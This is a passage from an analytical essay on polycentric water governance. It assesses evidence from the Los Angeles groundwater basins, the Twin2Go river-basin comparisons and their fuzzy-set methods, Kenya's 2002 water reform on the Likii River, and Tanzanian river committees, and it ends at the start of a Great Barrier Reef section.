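The Water Replenishment District's *Engineering Survey and Report* (2026) records lower pumping and a partial recovery in groundwater more than 60 years after the bargain. Annual pumping in Central and West Basins fell from a combined peak of 353,500 acre-feet to 213,471 in the year to September 2025. The water level in one long-monitored well between the spreading grounds fell from 138 feet above sea level in 1942 to 21 feet in 1957, then recovered to 87 feet by autumn 2025. The two basins' accumulated shortage of stored water fell from 1.08 million acre-feet in 1957 to about 669,000 in 2025.

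The recovery depends on constant maintenance. The courts' pumping limits add up to about 282,000 acre-feet a year, 63% above the natural safe yield that the state estimated in 1962. Users pump less than the limits allow, but in 2024-25 they still pumped 23% more than that yield. Most groundwater levels in the district are still below sea level, so the barriers have to keep running. Salt water remains trapped inland of the West Basin barrier, and a plant in Torrance has been removing salt from it since 2002. The district is now expanding that plant for a second time.

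The most impressive recent adaptation was the district's switch from imported to recycled water for replenishment. In 2011, drought and a lack of surplus water led Metropolitan to stop selling the discounted imports that the district had relied on. The district had used some recycled wastewater since 1962, and by 2020 it had the treatment plants and permits to use only recycled water. It expects to buy 90,200 acre-feet for 2026-27, with imports only as a backup. Having several possible suppliers helped the district make the switch. Ostrom had noted in the 1960s that the county's sanitation agency could offer recycled water for less than Metropolitan charged, which would strengthen the district's bargaining position. Pumpers now pay the district $480 per acre-foot, plus $12 for removing certain industrial chemicals.

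Legal rights to groundwater have been slower to change. The courts amended the Central and West Basin judgments in 2013 and 2014 so that pumpers could store water underground for later use. UCLA researchers say the county's polycentric system has adapted successfully, but warn that the established rights still limit how much water each party can store for a drought.

California had no statewide system of groundwater management until the Sustainable Groundwater Management Act of 2014. The act requires local agencies in the more heavily used basins to write plans and achieve sustainability within about 20 years, and the state can step in if they fail. In a 2016 talk reproduced in Maven's Notebook's *The role of adjudications in groundwater governance and management* (2017), Blomquist counted 127 basins that had to comply. The act names the Orange County Water District as the agency responsible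 for its area. It exempts Raymond, Central and West Basins from most of these requirements because court judgments already governed them, though they must still report to the state each year. In Central and West Basins, courts therefore still have the main say over whether pumping limits may exceed the natural supply.

### Other explanations for the recovery

Imported water deserves much of the credit. Metropolitan had built an expensive aqueduct and badly needed customers. In 1945 it sold less than 3% of the Colorado River water it claimed. The signers of West Basin's interim agreement cut their pumping by about 18,000 acre-feet, but by 1961 they were importing 90,000 acre-feet more than before 1955. They had shifted much of their growing demand to the Colorado, and the settlement might look less successful if its effects on that river were included.

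But access to imported water was not enough to make people stop pumping. Central Basin could buy Metropolitan's water directly from 1955, yet in January 1960 its pumpers were using only 3% of the capacity of their connections. Groundwater was cheaper, and pumping it protected their legal claims. In the first year of the interim agreement, imports rose by about 44,000 acre-feet and pumping fell by nearly the same amount. This is good evidence that the new rules changed behaviour, although the replenishment programme also helped raise water levels.

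Local wealth made the long negotiations affordable. Ten oil companies took 36% of West Basin's groundwater in 1945. Replacing the basin's storage with surface reservoirs would have cost at least $90 million, so even $5 million in legal costs was a reasonable investment. Small users had less to gain from a long case. Blomquist concluded that court settlements drove out many small pumpers, but he could not say how many, because suburbs were replacing farms at the same time.

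Strong courts were also essential, but advocates of polycentric governance count courts as part of it. Hawthorne refused to cooperate, and the pumpers could not have bound it without the courts. The case therefore offers little evidence that voluntary cooperation would work where a powerful user can ignore a judge.

The choice of case is a more serious problem. Seven of Blomquist's eight basins succeeded, but much of California had the same courts and the same freedom to organise, with worse results. The *May 2026 Semi Annual Groundwater Report* (2026) found that water levels in most of the state's monitored wells had declined over 20 years, with especially large losses of stored water in the Central Valley. The freedom to organise locally was clearly not enough to prevent these declines. Blomquist argued in 1992 that no single statewide programme could suit such different basins, but California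 had no such programme for him to study. The 2014 act will test a compromise in which local plans must meet a state minimum, and most of its deadlines fall in the early 2040s.

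## River basins compared across countries

The groundwater basins around Los Angeles lie in one rich region with strong courts, so their success is weak evidence about polycentric governance elsewhere. A broader test needs many places with different kinds of government. The comparison advocates cite most often is Twin2Go, a research project the European Commission funded from 2009 to 2011. Its researchers compared 29 river basins in Europe, Latin America, Africa and Asia and concluded that polycentric governance helps countries adapt to climate change.

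### The Twin2Go survey

The European Union had already funded seven projects that studied European rivers alongside rivers in developing countries or emerging economies. Each project had its own methods, so the Twin2Go team wrote a common questionnaire. According to Pahl-Wostl in *Multi-Level Learning Processes in (Water) Resource Governance Systems*, it had 98 indicators, divided into regime, context and performance. The regime questions covered water laws, the distribution of power and coordination among agencies. The context questions included corruption and the amount of water available. The performance questions covered the basin's response to climate change, how well managers monitored the water, the health of the river, and people's access to safe drinking water and sanitation.

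More than 100 experts supplied the answers between March and June 2010, according to Twin2Go's *Final Publishable Summary Report* (2011). They included scientists, officials, business people and members of non-governmental organisations. For most indicators, they picked a score from a fixed list. The team later edited the answers to make the scoring more consistent between basins. When a river crossed a border, each case covered only one country's part of it, such as the Dutch Rhine or the Brazilian side of the Cuareim.

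The team then compared the scores case by case, ran regressions with and without adjustments for context, and tabulated which features occurred together. Pahl-Wostl, Lebel and colleagues (2012), in *From applying panaceas to mastering complexity*, reported that regimes with dispersed power and effective coordination performed better across diverse contexts. The ability to respond to climate change was strongly related to polycentric governance, and also related to innovative ways of dealing with uncertainty, such as planning for several possible future climates. Legal frameworks had a weaker influence, which depended more on the context.

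Twin2Go described these results as the first "clear empirical evidence" that polycentric structures increase adaptive capacity. In policy advice based on the project, adelphi (2011), one of the research organisations involved, urged governments and donors to support reforms that spread authority among levels of administration and provide for coordination. It added that practices copied from another basin might take many years to mature.

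The survey measured each basin only once. It could show that polycentric basins had more advanced responses to climate change in 2010, but not whether the structure of government caused those responses or whether they led to fewer floods and shortages. It is therefore better evidence about adaptive capacity than about adaptation.

### How a fuzzy-set comparison works

A study with 98 indicators and only 29 basins has too many possible explanations and too few cases. In later papers, Claudia Pahl-Wostl and her colleague Christian Knieper used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (fsQCA), which looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. The sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis to allow for several routes to one result. In the fuzzy-set version, each case receives a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it meets each condition.

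The table gives scores for six invented basins. The last column shows the lower of each basin's scores for polycentric governance and good management.

| Basin | Polycentric | Wealthy | Well managed | Lower of polycentric and well managed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
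| F | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

A condition is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome is present whenever the condition is. With partial scores, this means each basin should score at least as high on management as on polycentric governance. Consistency measures how closely the basins meet this standard. Here it is 2.7 divided by 3.0, or 0.90, above the usual minimum of 0.8. It falls short of 1 because basins A, C and E each score slightly lower on management than on polycentric governance.

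Coverage, the share of the outcome that the condition accounts for, is 2.7 divided by 3.5, or 0.77. Basin D lowers coverage the most because it is well managed without being polycentric. The same fraction tests whether a condition is necessary, meaning that the outcome never occurs without it. Researchers usually require at least 0.9 for necessity, so polycentric governance is sufficient in this example but not necessary.

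Wealth, however, has higher consistency (0.92) and coverage (0.97) than polycentric governance. A researcher who scored only polycentric governance would find that it reliably leads to good management, but would miss a stronger explanation.

Low scores can make a condition look sufficient for both good and bad management. A stricter measure, the proportional reduction in inconsistency (PRI), removes this overlap. In the example, the PRI for polycentric governance is 0.83, above the minimum of 0.7 that Knieper and Pahl-Wostl (2016) required in *A Comparative Analysis of Water Governance, Water Management, and Environmental Performance*.

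A basin's score on a combination, such as "wealthy and polycentric", is its lowest score on any of the parts, so Basin D would score 0.2. The researcher then sorts the basins by whether they are above or below 0.5 on each condition. Four conditions make 16 possible combinations. Software keeps the combinations that are consistent enough and drops any condition that makes no difference.

The results depend partly on how researchers convert raw data into scores, for example what income they treat as fully "high". Knieper and Pahl-Wostl acknowledged that this step is somewhat arbitrary and published the rules they used.

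### Polycentric, fragmented and centralised basins

In 2014, Pahl-Wostl and Knieper used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (fsQCA) to sort 27 basins by how dispersed power was and how well agencies coordinated. Coordination can be vertical, between levels of government, or horizontal, between sectors or places at the same level. Pahl-Wostl's *From Panaceas Towards a Diagnostic Approach in Water Governance and Management* lists three regimes that the data confirmed, with typical cases.

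| Regime | Dispersal of power and resources | Vertical coordination | Horizontal coordination | Performance | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polycentric | High | High | High | High | Rhine (Netherlands), Thames (UK) |
| Fragmented | High | Low | Low | Low | Brahmaputra (India), Cauca (Colombia) |
| Centralised | Low | Low | Low | Low | Amudarya (Uzbekistan), Baker (Chile) |

Pahl-Wostl calls the last regime "centralized rent seeking". Rent-seeking means using power or influence to gain wealth without producing anything. These governments concentrated power but coordinated badly, so they do not represent centralised governance in general well. *Comparative case study analysis*, by Pahl-Wostl, Basurto and Villamayor-Tomas, describes four ideal types from the 2014 paper, one for each combination of high or low dispersal and coordination. The table of confirmed regimes does not include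 a central government that coordinates its agencies well.

The polycentric basins did better than two groups with poor coordination, so coordination alone might explain the difference. The comparison between polycentric and fragmented basins does support the conclusion that dispersing power without coordination is risky. To find out whether dispersal itself helps, researchers would need to compare the Rhine and the Thames with similar rivers under an effective central authority.

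Knieper and Pahl-Wostl's 2016 paper gives detailed figures on a related question, namely which conditions lead to good water management. They defined good management as responding well to pollution incidents, monitoring water and weather thoroughly, and understanding the groundwater. They dropped one Ecuadorian basin because of missing data and added the Rio Grande in the United States, which kept the total at 29.

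Only the combination of high income, low corruption and polycentric governance passed the tests. It had a consistency of 0.884, a PRI of 0.742 and a coverage of 0.690. The six basins that fit it were the Dutch Rhine, the Thames, the Elbe in Germany, the Norrström in Sweden, the Upper Guadiana in Spain and the Rio Grande.

Four other basins had fairly good management without this combination: the Upper Cauca, the Bang Pakong in Thailand, the Volga and the Tisza. However, the Cauca is also one of Pahl-Wostl's typical fragmented regimes with low performance. Both results can be right, because the 2014 paper was about adapting to climate change and the 2016 paper was about monitoring and pollution. How well a basin scores can depend a lot on which kind of performance researchers choose to measure.

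### Several papers, one set of scores

The 2012, 2014 and 2016 papers all use the Twin2Go data. They differ in method and in a few cases, but the same experts gave most of the scores in the same few months. The four researchers who wrote the 2012 paper also used 28 of the cases to study how well institutions fit their rivers. A reader who counts these papers as separate confirmations will overestimate the strength of the evidence, because a mistake in the 2010 scores could affect all of them.

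*Adaptive water management and policy learning in a changing climate*, an earlier study by Huntjens, Pahl-Wostl and colleagues, does not solve the problem. It compared eight water management regimes in Europe, Africa and Asia. It linked better cooperation and information management to more policy learning, and more learning to more advanced plans for floods and droughts. Pahl-Wostl's summary also stresses a balance between bottom-up and top-down processes. The eight basins came from NeWater, one of the seven projects that Twin2Go later combined.

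### Coordination as part of the definition

Pahl-Wostl and Knieper's scoring method shows how the word "effective" in their definition can make success part of the concept. In their 2016 paper, they score dispersal of power, vertical coordination and horizontal coordination, then set the final score halfway between the average of the three scores and the lowest of them.

Suppose a basin scores 0.9 for dispersal, 0.9 for vertical coordination and 0.2 for horizontal coordination. The average is 0.67 and the lowest score is 0.2, so the final score, midway between them, is 0.43. This is below 0.5, so the basin is classed as not polycentric. If its water and farming ministries are in constant contact but can't agree on anything, that failure would remove the basin from the polycentric group instead of counting as evidence against polycentric governance.

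The measure of dispersal creates a similar problem because it includes an indicator called "technical capacity and economies of scale". A district with legal authority but no engineers could receive a lower score for polycentricity. Engineers also help monitor rivers and respond to spills, which is how the authors measure good management. Capacity may therefore raise the scores for both the supposed cause and the outcome.

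Pahl-Wostl distinguishes governance, which sets the rules, from management, which is the work people do under them. This distinction is a reasonable reply to the charge that the finding is true by definition. Two ministries can coordinate perfectly and still own too few instruments to measure a river's flow. Good management is therefore a separate outcome from governance, and the data could have shown no link between them.

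adelphi explicitly advised governments to pair dispersed authority with coordination, rather than simply decentralise. The evidence supports this advice better than it supports the claim that having many decision centres improves adaptation. Other writers go wrong when they cite Twin2Go for that broader claim while using a definition of polycentric governance that leaves out effective coordination.

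### The experts' scores

The same groups of experts scored both the regimes and much of their performance. An expert with a high opinion of Dutch water authorities might generously rate both their coordination and their response to climate change. The two scores would then rise together even if coordination and response had no effect on each other.

The results contain some evidence for this worry and some against it. For drinking water and sanitation, Twin2Go could use outside measurements from international statistics, such as the share of people with an improved water source. These outcomes seemed to depend on a country's general economic and institutional development, not on its water governance. But access to taps and toilets may depend more on national wealth than on how a country manages its rivers.

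The experts rated several rivers as fairly healthy in places they considered badly governed, which suggests that they did not let a general impression of each place decide every answer.

As precautions, Twin2Go used fixed answers, combined related indicators so that no single score mattered too much, and put its data online for others to check. Its editing could correct for one panel being stricter than the rest, but not for a basin's reputation influencing all the experts. It would have been safer for one group to score the institutions and another, unaware of those scores, to judge the results. Garrick and De Stefano, in *Adaptive Capacity in Federal Rivers*, found that such comparisons tend to record whether an institutional feature is present more than how well it works.

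### Wealth and honest government

Twin2Go researchers found that context, including national wealth, explained much of the variation between basins but "seldom" accounted for the links between governance and performance. Wealth could produce such links because rich countries can afford both monitoring stations and the staff that coordination requires. The researchers' regressions adjusted for context, although with 29 cases such adjustments are imprecise.

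Knieper and Pahl-Wostl tested income more directly. In their data, high income alone had a consistency of 0.765 as a route to good management, slightly below the 0.8 minimum, and a coverage of 0.894. Adding low corruption and polycentric governance raised the consistency to 0.884 but cut the coverage to 0.690. The combination was a more reliable sign of good management than income alone, but accounted for less of the good management in the sample. Income also fell just short of the 0.9 needed to count as a necessary condition.

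Polycentric governance helped explain good management beyond wealth and low corruption, since the simplest formula the software could find for good management still included it. That implies that the sample had at least one rich, low-corruption basin that was not polycentric, and that such basins were not reliably well managed. There may have been very few of them, however, and they may have had little pollution to manage, since none of the eight lightly used basins in the sample had good management.

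The sample lacked the most informative cases, poorer basins that combined heavy use with low corruption and polycentric governance. All six basins that fitted the successful combination were in Europe or North America. The data are therefore of little help in judging whether polycentric governance would work in a poor country that still lacks money and honest officials.

### Inside the Rhine and the Pearl River

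*The Link Between Polycentrism and Adaptive Capacity in River Basin Governance Systems* (Da Silveira and Richards, 2013) compares how governments respond to change in the basins of the Rhine and the Pearl River, or Zhujiang, in southern China. The Rhine passes through several independent countries, including federations such as Germany and Switzerland, while a single national government has authority over nearly all of the Pearl River's basin.

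The contrast in structure is useful, but the two regions also differ in wealth, climate, political system and how long they have had heavy industry, any of which could affect how they adapt. The study is therefore more useful for finding out how adaptation happens than for estimating how much polycentric governance contributes to it.

Cooperation on both rivers seems to have depended on more than formal structure. In a follow-up study, *Organizing cross-sectoral collaboration in river basin management*, Silveira, Junier and colleagues (2016) examined how different sectors worked together on the Rhine and the Pearl. They found that networks of people and organisations were central to starting and sustaining cooperation, as was the state. Both can exist under centralised or polycentric government.

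Pahl-Wostl and three colleagues compared more similar cases when they studied flood management on the Dutch Rhine, the German Rhine and the Hungarian part of the Tisza. In the Netherlands, the national government dominated, and its water agency, Rijkswaterstaat, linked the levels of government. In Germany, the federal states had more autonomy and the national government was comparatively weak. The Dutch had gone further in rethinking flood policy and putting the new ideas into practice. New ideas were also emerging in Germany, but coordination was weak.

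Dutch and German experience with floods complicates a simple reading of the Twin2Go results, which treat the Dutch Rhine as a typical polycentric regime. On floods, the Netherlands seems to have benefited from a strong national agency, while the more dispersed German system lagged behind. The Netherlands can still qualify as polycentric, because its regional water boards raise their own taxes.

A dominant national government does not guarantee adaptation, however. Hungary had one too, but it did little to apply the new ideas about floods, which came mostly from an informal network of people at the local, regional and national levels. The Dutch advantage may therefore have come from an agency that both linked the levels and could act on what it learned.

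The flood study also found that such changes took decades and often followed disasters, which gave reformers an opportunity to act. Two countries with equally good institutions could look very different in a survey if only one had recently flooded.

### Better governance without healthier rivers

The Twin2Go researchers found no clear link between good basin governance and healthy rivers, although they had expected one. Several rivers in fairly good condition were in countries with poor governance. Pahl-Wostl, Lebel and colleagues concluded that economic and institutional development tends to serve people's needs at the expense of the environment.

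Knieper and Pahl-Wostl looked for an explanation in how heavily people used each basin, which they measured by combining population, farmland, income and changes to the river's natural flow. Light use alone was sufficient for a healthy river (consistency 0.891, coverage 0.670), which they judged by its water quality and aquatic life. Seven of the eight lightly used basins had healthy rivers, although none had good management.

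The eight included the Baker in Chile, a typical centralised regime with low performance in Pahl-Wostl's table. They also included the Okavango in Namibia, the Raidak in Bhutan and the Inner Niger Delta in Mali. These poorly managed rivers were healthy because they had few people, farms or dams to harm them, which also gave governments less reason to build elaborate systems to protect them.

Results were mixed among heavily used rivers. The Norrström, Upper Guadiana, Rio Grande, Volga and Bang Pakong had fairly good management but were in worse condition. The Rhine, Elbe and Thames were in fairly good condition despite very heavy use. Knieper and Pahl-Wostl suggested that advanced management might have helped those three, but they could not explain why it had not helped the Norrström.

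Their main reply was that the study measured the wrong thing. A river that was filthy in 1970 and mediocre in 2010 may be a greater success than one that nobody polluted. They recommended that future studies measure how much a river has improved, allowing for the pressure on it, and pointed out that Europe's waters had become much cleaner over 25 years. This is a fair defence of water management, and it matches the idea that holding steady in worsening conditions can count as adaptation. But the Twin2Go data contain no such measure of improvement, so they cannot show that polycentric governance made rivers healthier.

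Knieper and Pahl-Wostl concluded that countries whose rivers are still in good condition would protect them better by preventing the growth of heavy use than by adopting sophisticated management after the damage. Much of the pressure on rivers comes from farming and economic growth, over which water agencies have limited control however well they coordinate.

### Forty-one cases and three routes to success

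Bilalova, Jager and colleagues (2025) avoid some of these problems in *Successful water governance pathways across problem contexts*. They scored decentralisation and coordination as separate conditions, so a combined score could not mask either one. They took their cases from a review of 165 published studies instead of the Twin2Go questionnaire, and used improvement in the water problem as the outcome.

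The study covered two problems, farms that use too much groundwater and pollution of surface water. It used the 20 most complete cases for each problem, plus one more, because many cases had missing information. Expert surveys and other publications filled the remaining gaps. A case counted as a success if the original researchers reported that governance had improved the sustainability of the water, and as a failure if governance had not solved the problem or had made it worse.

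A fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (fsQCA) found three combinations of conditions that led to success. "Capacity" means having enough money, staff, technical skill and knowledge to carry out policies. "Fit" means that institutions match the area, timing and natural connections of the problem. "Adaptiveness" means that decision-makers can change course and that they use scientific and local knowledge.

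| Route to success | Problem | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Surface water pollution | Capacity, without decentralisation | Wastewater treatment in Tlaxcala, Mexico |
| Participatory | Surface water pollution | Capacity, participation by non-state groups, adaptiveness | Clean-up of the St. Lawrence River, Canada |
| Decentralised and coordinated | Either problem | Capacity, fit, coordination, decentralisation, adaptiveness | Restoration project at Tuppal Creek, Australia |

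Together, the three routes had a consistency of 0.98 and a coverage of 0.67, and all but three of the successful cases followed at least one of them. No single feature of governance guaranteed success. Capacity was the only condition common to all three routes, and its score of 0.89 was just below the usual threshold for a necessary condition.

The decentralised and coordinated route is the closest to polycentric governance, and it was the most common, with nine cases and a coverage of 0.45. Every groundwater success that the analysis explained followed this route. The basins around Los Angeles had a similar mix of local control, coordination and money, and they made more progress once they had a district whose boundaries matched the problem. These findings give some support to the prediction that local centres adapt well when they have the resources to act and at least one body covers the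 whole problem.

A wider range of governance arrangements could deal with pollution. In Tlaxcala, a hierarchical government with enough money increased the share of wastewater it treated, although municipalities had little part in the decisions. The main problem there was municipal sewage, and treatment plants were an obvious solution. Pollution in the St. Lawrence came from factories, towns and farms, and the Canadian and Quebec governments both had responsibilities there. The clean-up involved local communities and went through several phases, each drawing on lessons from earlier work. A central authority may be enough when the source and remedy are clear, while a problem with many causes needs more participants. However, the evidence for relying on a central authority is thin because only two cases did so.

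Bilalova and colleagues relied on the original researchers to judge success, and warned that researchers may prefer to publish results that confirm what they already believe. Choosing the cases with the most complete information may also have favoured places that researchers had studied closely. The failures are still informative, since most of the combinations that led to failure lacked capacity. The exception was a decentralised system that fitted its groundwater problem poorly and let farms deplete the supply. The combinations that failed for both problems lacked capacity, fit and coordination, in some cases after governments had handed power to lower levels.

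## Kenya's water reform of 2002

The surveys of river basins compared different places at a single moment, whereas Kenya's 2002 reform lets researchers compare the same place before and after a change in how its rivers were governed. Kenya made this change with little money for enforcement. Much of the research comes from the upper Ewaso Ng'iro basin, which begins on the north-western slopes of Mount Kenya.

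### From central control to shared authority

In Kenya, colonial officials introduced British riparian law, which ties rights in a river to the land along its banks. Soon after independence in 1963, the state took full legal control of water. Baldwin's *Polycentric governance and irrigation reform in Kenya*, which draws on archives and fieldwork, reports that governments centralised control to raise farm output, but that by the 1980s the system was in disarray and conflicts over water were common. These conflicts sometimes led to threats, fights and damaged equipment, according to *Community Water Governance on Mount Kenya* (Dell'Angelo, McCord and colleagues, 2016). The central system was also expensive to run and hard to monitor.

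In 1997, water users advised by non-governmental organisations formed Kenya's first water users' association to reduce conflict over their river. It worked well enough to attract the national government's attention. The Water Act of 2002 gave such associations legal recognition and encouraged people to form more of them.

| Level | Body | Main role after the 2002 act |
|---|---|---|
| National | Ministry of Water and Irrigation | Sets policy |
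| National | Water Resources Management Authority | Issues permits to take water and enforces the law |
| Catchment | Advisory committees | Advise the authority on permits and on sharing water |
| River | Water resource users' association | Agrees how members will share the river and hears their disputes |
| Community | Community water project | Runs a pipe network and divides water among households |

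The levels overlap, since the national authority and the users' association can both limit how much water a farm takes from the river. The associations receive instructions from the authority and the ministry, but Dell'Angelo and colleagues describe the relationship as mutual influence rather than strict hierarchy.

### Sharing the Likii River

The Likii is one of the basin's tributaries. Rainfall in the area drops from more than 1,000 mm a year high on the mountain to about 475 mm in the lowlands. Smallholders in the upper and middle areas grow maize, potatoes and beans, and large commercial farms grow flowers and other crops for export. Most people further down keep livestock. The Likii users' association includes nine community water projects, two commercial farms, a wildlife conservancy and the water company of Nanyuki, a nearby town.

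Each project's households elect a committee, whose chair sits on the association's management committee. The association sets a timetable for taking water from the river and assigns intake pipes of different widths, partly according to how many people each project serves. When water is scarce, the projects ration their share among households. A household that stops paying its fees will usually have its water cut off, and one that tampers with the pipes may lose its membership. If a neighbouring community breaks a sharing agreement, a project can complain to the association and usually also to the national authority.

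Upstream farmers can take the water first, so the hardest task is persuading them to leave some for others. *Collective action in a polycentric water governance system* (2018) used surveys and interviews to study cooperation across the basin after the reform, and found that upstream users had cut their use to meet downstream needs. Regulations and formal ways of resolving conflict gave them a reason to cooperate. Belonging to the same association also helped users share information and build trust.

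That study concluded that several decision centres with overlapping authority were necessary for such cooperation, but not sufficient. The poor record of fragmented basins elsewhere fits the claim that they are not sufficient. That they are necessary is harder to establish from one basin, especially since the 1997 association had helped users before the act created the new system.

### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

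In a 2017 study, Paul McCord and colleagues used archives and a 2013 survey of water managers to compare water governance before and after the reform. Baldwin and colleagues, in their 2023 review, list the study as one of the few with explicit predictions about the benefits or costs of polycentric governance. They also count it among nearly a dozen studies that found opportunities for experimentation and learning. They include it, too, among the studies that treat the polycentric system itself as an innovation, in this case a response to an outside shock.

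Baldwin argued that polycentric governance suits Kenya better than central control did because conditions vary widely from place to place and government agencies have few resources. The best evidence for this is the decline in conflicts. Dell'Angelo and colleagues are more critical of the results, but they also report a consensus that the reform increased dialogue and participation and reduced conflict.

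It is harder to know how much of the improvement the new structure caused. The act applied to the whole country, so no similar Kenyan basin kept the old system. Kenya also elected a new government in December 2002, and rainfall varies from year to year. Managers who help run the new bodies may judge them generously. These studies all cover the same basin, and several researchers worked on more than one of them, so the findings are not fully independent.

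The old system is also a weak standard of comparison. Its central bureaucracy had failed and could not monitor its own rivers, so almost any arrangement that recruited local users might have done better. Like the comparison of national basins, this one does not include a central authority that works.

Growth in the number of associations and rules shows that people used their new powers, but not that more water reached farms and homes in a drought. Lower conflict is closer to a real result, but households can share a shortage peacefully and still go without water.

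### How much water households received

Dell’Angelo and colleagues measured water where people used it, in five of the Likii's community projects. They interviewed 30 households in each project, as well as members of the management committees. They also selected 67 households near the beginning, middle and end of the pipes. From July 2013 to January 2014, trained local people timed how long each tap took to fill an 18-litre bucket.

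| Project | Households measured | Average flow (litres per minute) | Lowest and highest household flow | Days without water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11.8 | 7.0 and 15.5 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 19 | 11.1 | 6.1 and 17.2 | 4.1% |
| 3 | 10 | 12.5 | 8.6 and 16.3 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 10 | 5.9 | 3.7 and 7.8 | 26.6% |
| 5 | 18 | 9.0 | 5.5 and 15.0 | 9.6% |

The last column counts only days when a household should have had water, so it excludes days when a household was cut off for unpaid fees. In the fourth project, taps failed on more than a quarter of the days counted. The projects' own rules entitle members to a fair share, but within each project the best-supplied household received about two or three times as much water as the worst-supplied. Neither distance from the intake nor position along the pipe seemed to explain the differences.

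All five projects had broadly followed the eight principles that Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lasting systems for managing shared resources, such as clear boundaries, monitoring by users and penalties that increase with repeated offences. Their results differed greatly despite these good formal rules. The committees spent much of their time collecting fees, maintaining pipes and holding meetings. They paid little attention to information such as household flows, so they could easily miss an inequality that nobody was measuring.

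The projects' rules were also much alike, and Dell'Angelo and colleagues worried that the reform might have replaced one rigid system with another. Projects that all follow one template can't test different rules in parallel. However, the fourth project rotated water among households only during shortages, while the others did so routinely. It also had the lowest flows, but one project is too few to show that its rule caused this.

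These communities have had to adapt as the population of the upper basin grew from 50,000 in 1960 to 500,000 in 2000. Over the past half century, rain has also become less frequent but heavier, so rivers may run low just when farmers most need to irrigate. Even projects that ration water fairly cannot save it from a storm for the dry weeks that follow if they don't have enough storage.

Some projects did change their rules in response. One grew from 279 members in about 2008 to 366 in 2013, then stopped accepting new ones because it did not have enough water. Another closed its membership, and a third had only recently begun rotating water in dry periods. Closing a project protects its members' supply, but it may be maladaptive for people outside the project, who have to find water elsewhere. Poor households already struggled to pay the joining fee, and without water for crops they had less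 chance of ever affording it.

Enforcement remained weak along the river as a whole. The association had too few staff for such a large area, and people often took water without permission. The reform gave more people a reason to watch the river, but it did not solve the monitoring problem that had undermined central control.

### When new bodies displace old ones

Polycentric reforms can also weaken the local institutions they are meant to empower. Baldwin and colleagues cite seven studies, mostly about the global South, that raise this concern, and find that the danger is greatest when outsiders such as donors and international organisations propose the new bodies. An official who counts decision centres may record progress even when a new centre has taken authority from an older one that worked.

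This happened in northern Tanzania, where farmers around the city of Arusha had already created committees to share their rivers. *Understanding the Emergence and Functioning of River Committees* (2011) traced three of these committees mainly to drought and conflict over water, Arusha's rapid growth, and new markets for crops. The committees allocated water among small farms, commercial farms and towns. Komakech, Condon and van der Zaag found in *The role of statutory and local rules in allocating water* that everyone on the nearby Nduruma River had to follow the local rules, even though the state had its own permit system.

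The state's basin water board and its partners, including foreign aid organisations, then designed four new associations for the wider Kikuletwa catchment, which contains 15 major rivers and parts of six districts. A survey had identified the existing groups, but the designers concentrated on creating new ones. On the Themi River, for example, they formed a new committee and brought in some members from the older committees. The board registered the four associations and launched them in early 2011. Two had not begun to function when researchers finished their fieldwork, and none had managed to collect fees. Leaders paid the running costs themselves, and the associations' motorcycles went unused for lack of fuel.

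One of the associations soon came into conflict with villagers who farmed around the Boloti wetland. The villagers had formed a group in 2010 to protect the wetland and had planted 2,000 trees to mark its edge. In March 2011, the association's leaders ordered the farmers to leave and told all water users to register and pay a fee. The villagers said they had never heard of any meetings or elections to set up the association. The manager of a coffee estate that had its own claim to the wetland supported the association's chairman. The new association looked to the villagers like another way for their opponents to control the land.

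The board replied that the new associations built on local groups, which could continue their work at a lower level, and that committee members had received too little training in how to work with them. But more training would not have fixed a design that gave the older committees such a small role. Those committees already connected water users with village and district governments, so the board could have started with them and joined them together.

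Research in the Pacific supports a better reply to the objection. In a 2017 study cited by Baldwin and colleagues, Aswani and colleagues found that accountability under polycentric governance depends on how reformers fit new institutions into existing ones, so it is not inherently weak. Fiji's land tenure system helped its polycentric reforms succeed, but the same reforms would probably not work in the Solomon Islands or Vanuatu, where land tenure differs.

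Kenya's Likii association was better connected to the bodies below it than the Tanzanian associations were, because the people who ran the community projects also ran the association. But only households that owned land in the project's area could join. Critics of the 2002 act have argued that it excluded herders and the rural poor. Customary water law also survives in parts of Kenya, including among the Marakwet in the west. Connecting new bodies to old ones protects only the groups that the reformers recognise.

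The idea that "it depends on the connection" is more useful as a check before a reform begins than as an explanation afterward, when it could excuse any failure. Reformers can find out who already allocates the water, whether those people will have seats on the new body, and whether ordinary users know it exists.

### The counties and the Water Act of 2016

Kenya's 2010 constitution later added another level of government, creating 47 counties that began work after elections in March 2013. The counties became responsible for water and sanitation services, while the national government continued to regulate rivers and groundwater. A river can cross several counties, so a county that wants more water for its towns may come into conflict with users outside its borders.

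The Water Act of 2016 replaced the 2002 act and adjusted the system to fit the counties. It replaced the earlier national authority with a new Water Resources Authority, and the advisory committees with basin committees. Users' associations kept their role in managing rivers cooperatively and settling disputes, and basin committees can hire them for some tasks. Such contracts could help pay for the staff that the Likii association lacked, but they could also make the associations more dependent on the committees.

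Later research has turned to larger public works. Water Integrity Network's *Community focused polycentric governance of water supply systems for climate resilience* describes a project begun in 2023 to study how far a community-focused, polycentric approach was in use at the Namanga Dam in Kajiado County. Unlike rationing, dams can store water for dry periods, but they have often caused serious social and environmental harm, partly because planners did not involve the people affected.

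The managers' survey and the household measurements on the Likii both date from 2013, when the counties were only months old, so neither can show whether the counties have made it easier or harder to share a river. Repeating the bucket measurements during a drought, on rivers with strong and weak users' associations, would test adaptation much better than another count of institutions would.

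## The Great Barrier Reef since 1975

Studies of Kenya's reform cover about a decade, but Australia's Great Barrier Reef has had several decision centres for more than forty years, long enough for researchers to see the system succeed and then weaken. The reef runs for about 2,300 kilometres along the Queensland coast, and the marine park that protects it covers 344,000 square kilometres. Coral reefs make up only 6% of the park, which also includes seagrass beds, soft seabed and deeper water.

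### Who governs the reef

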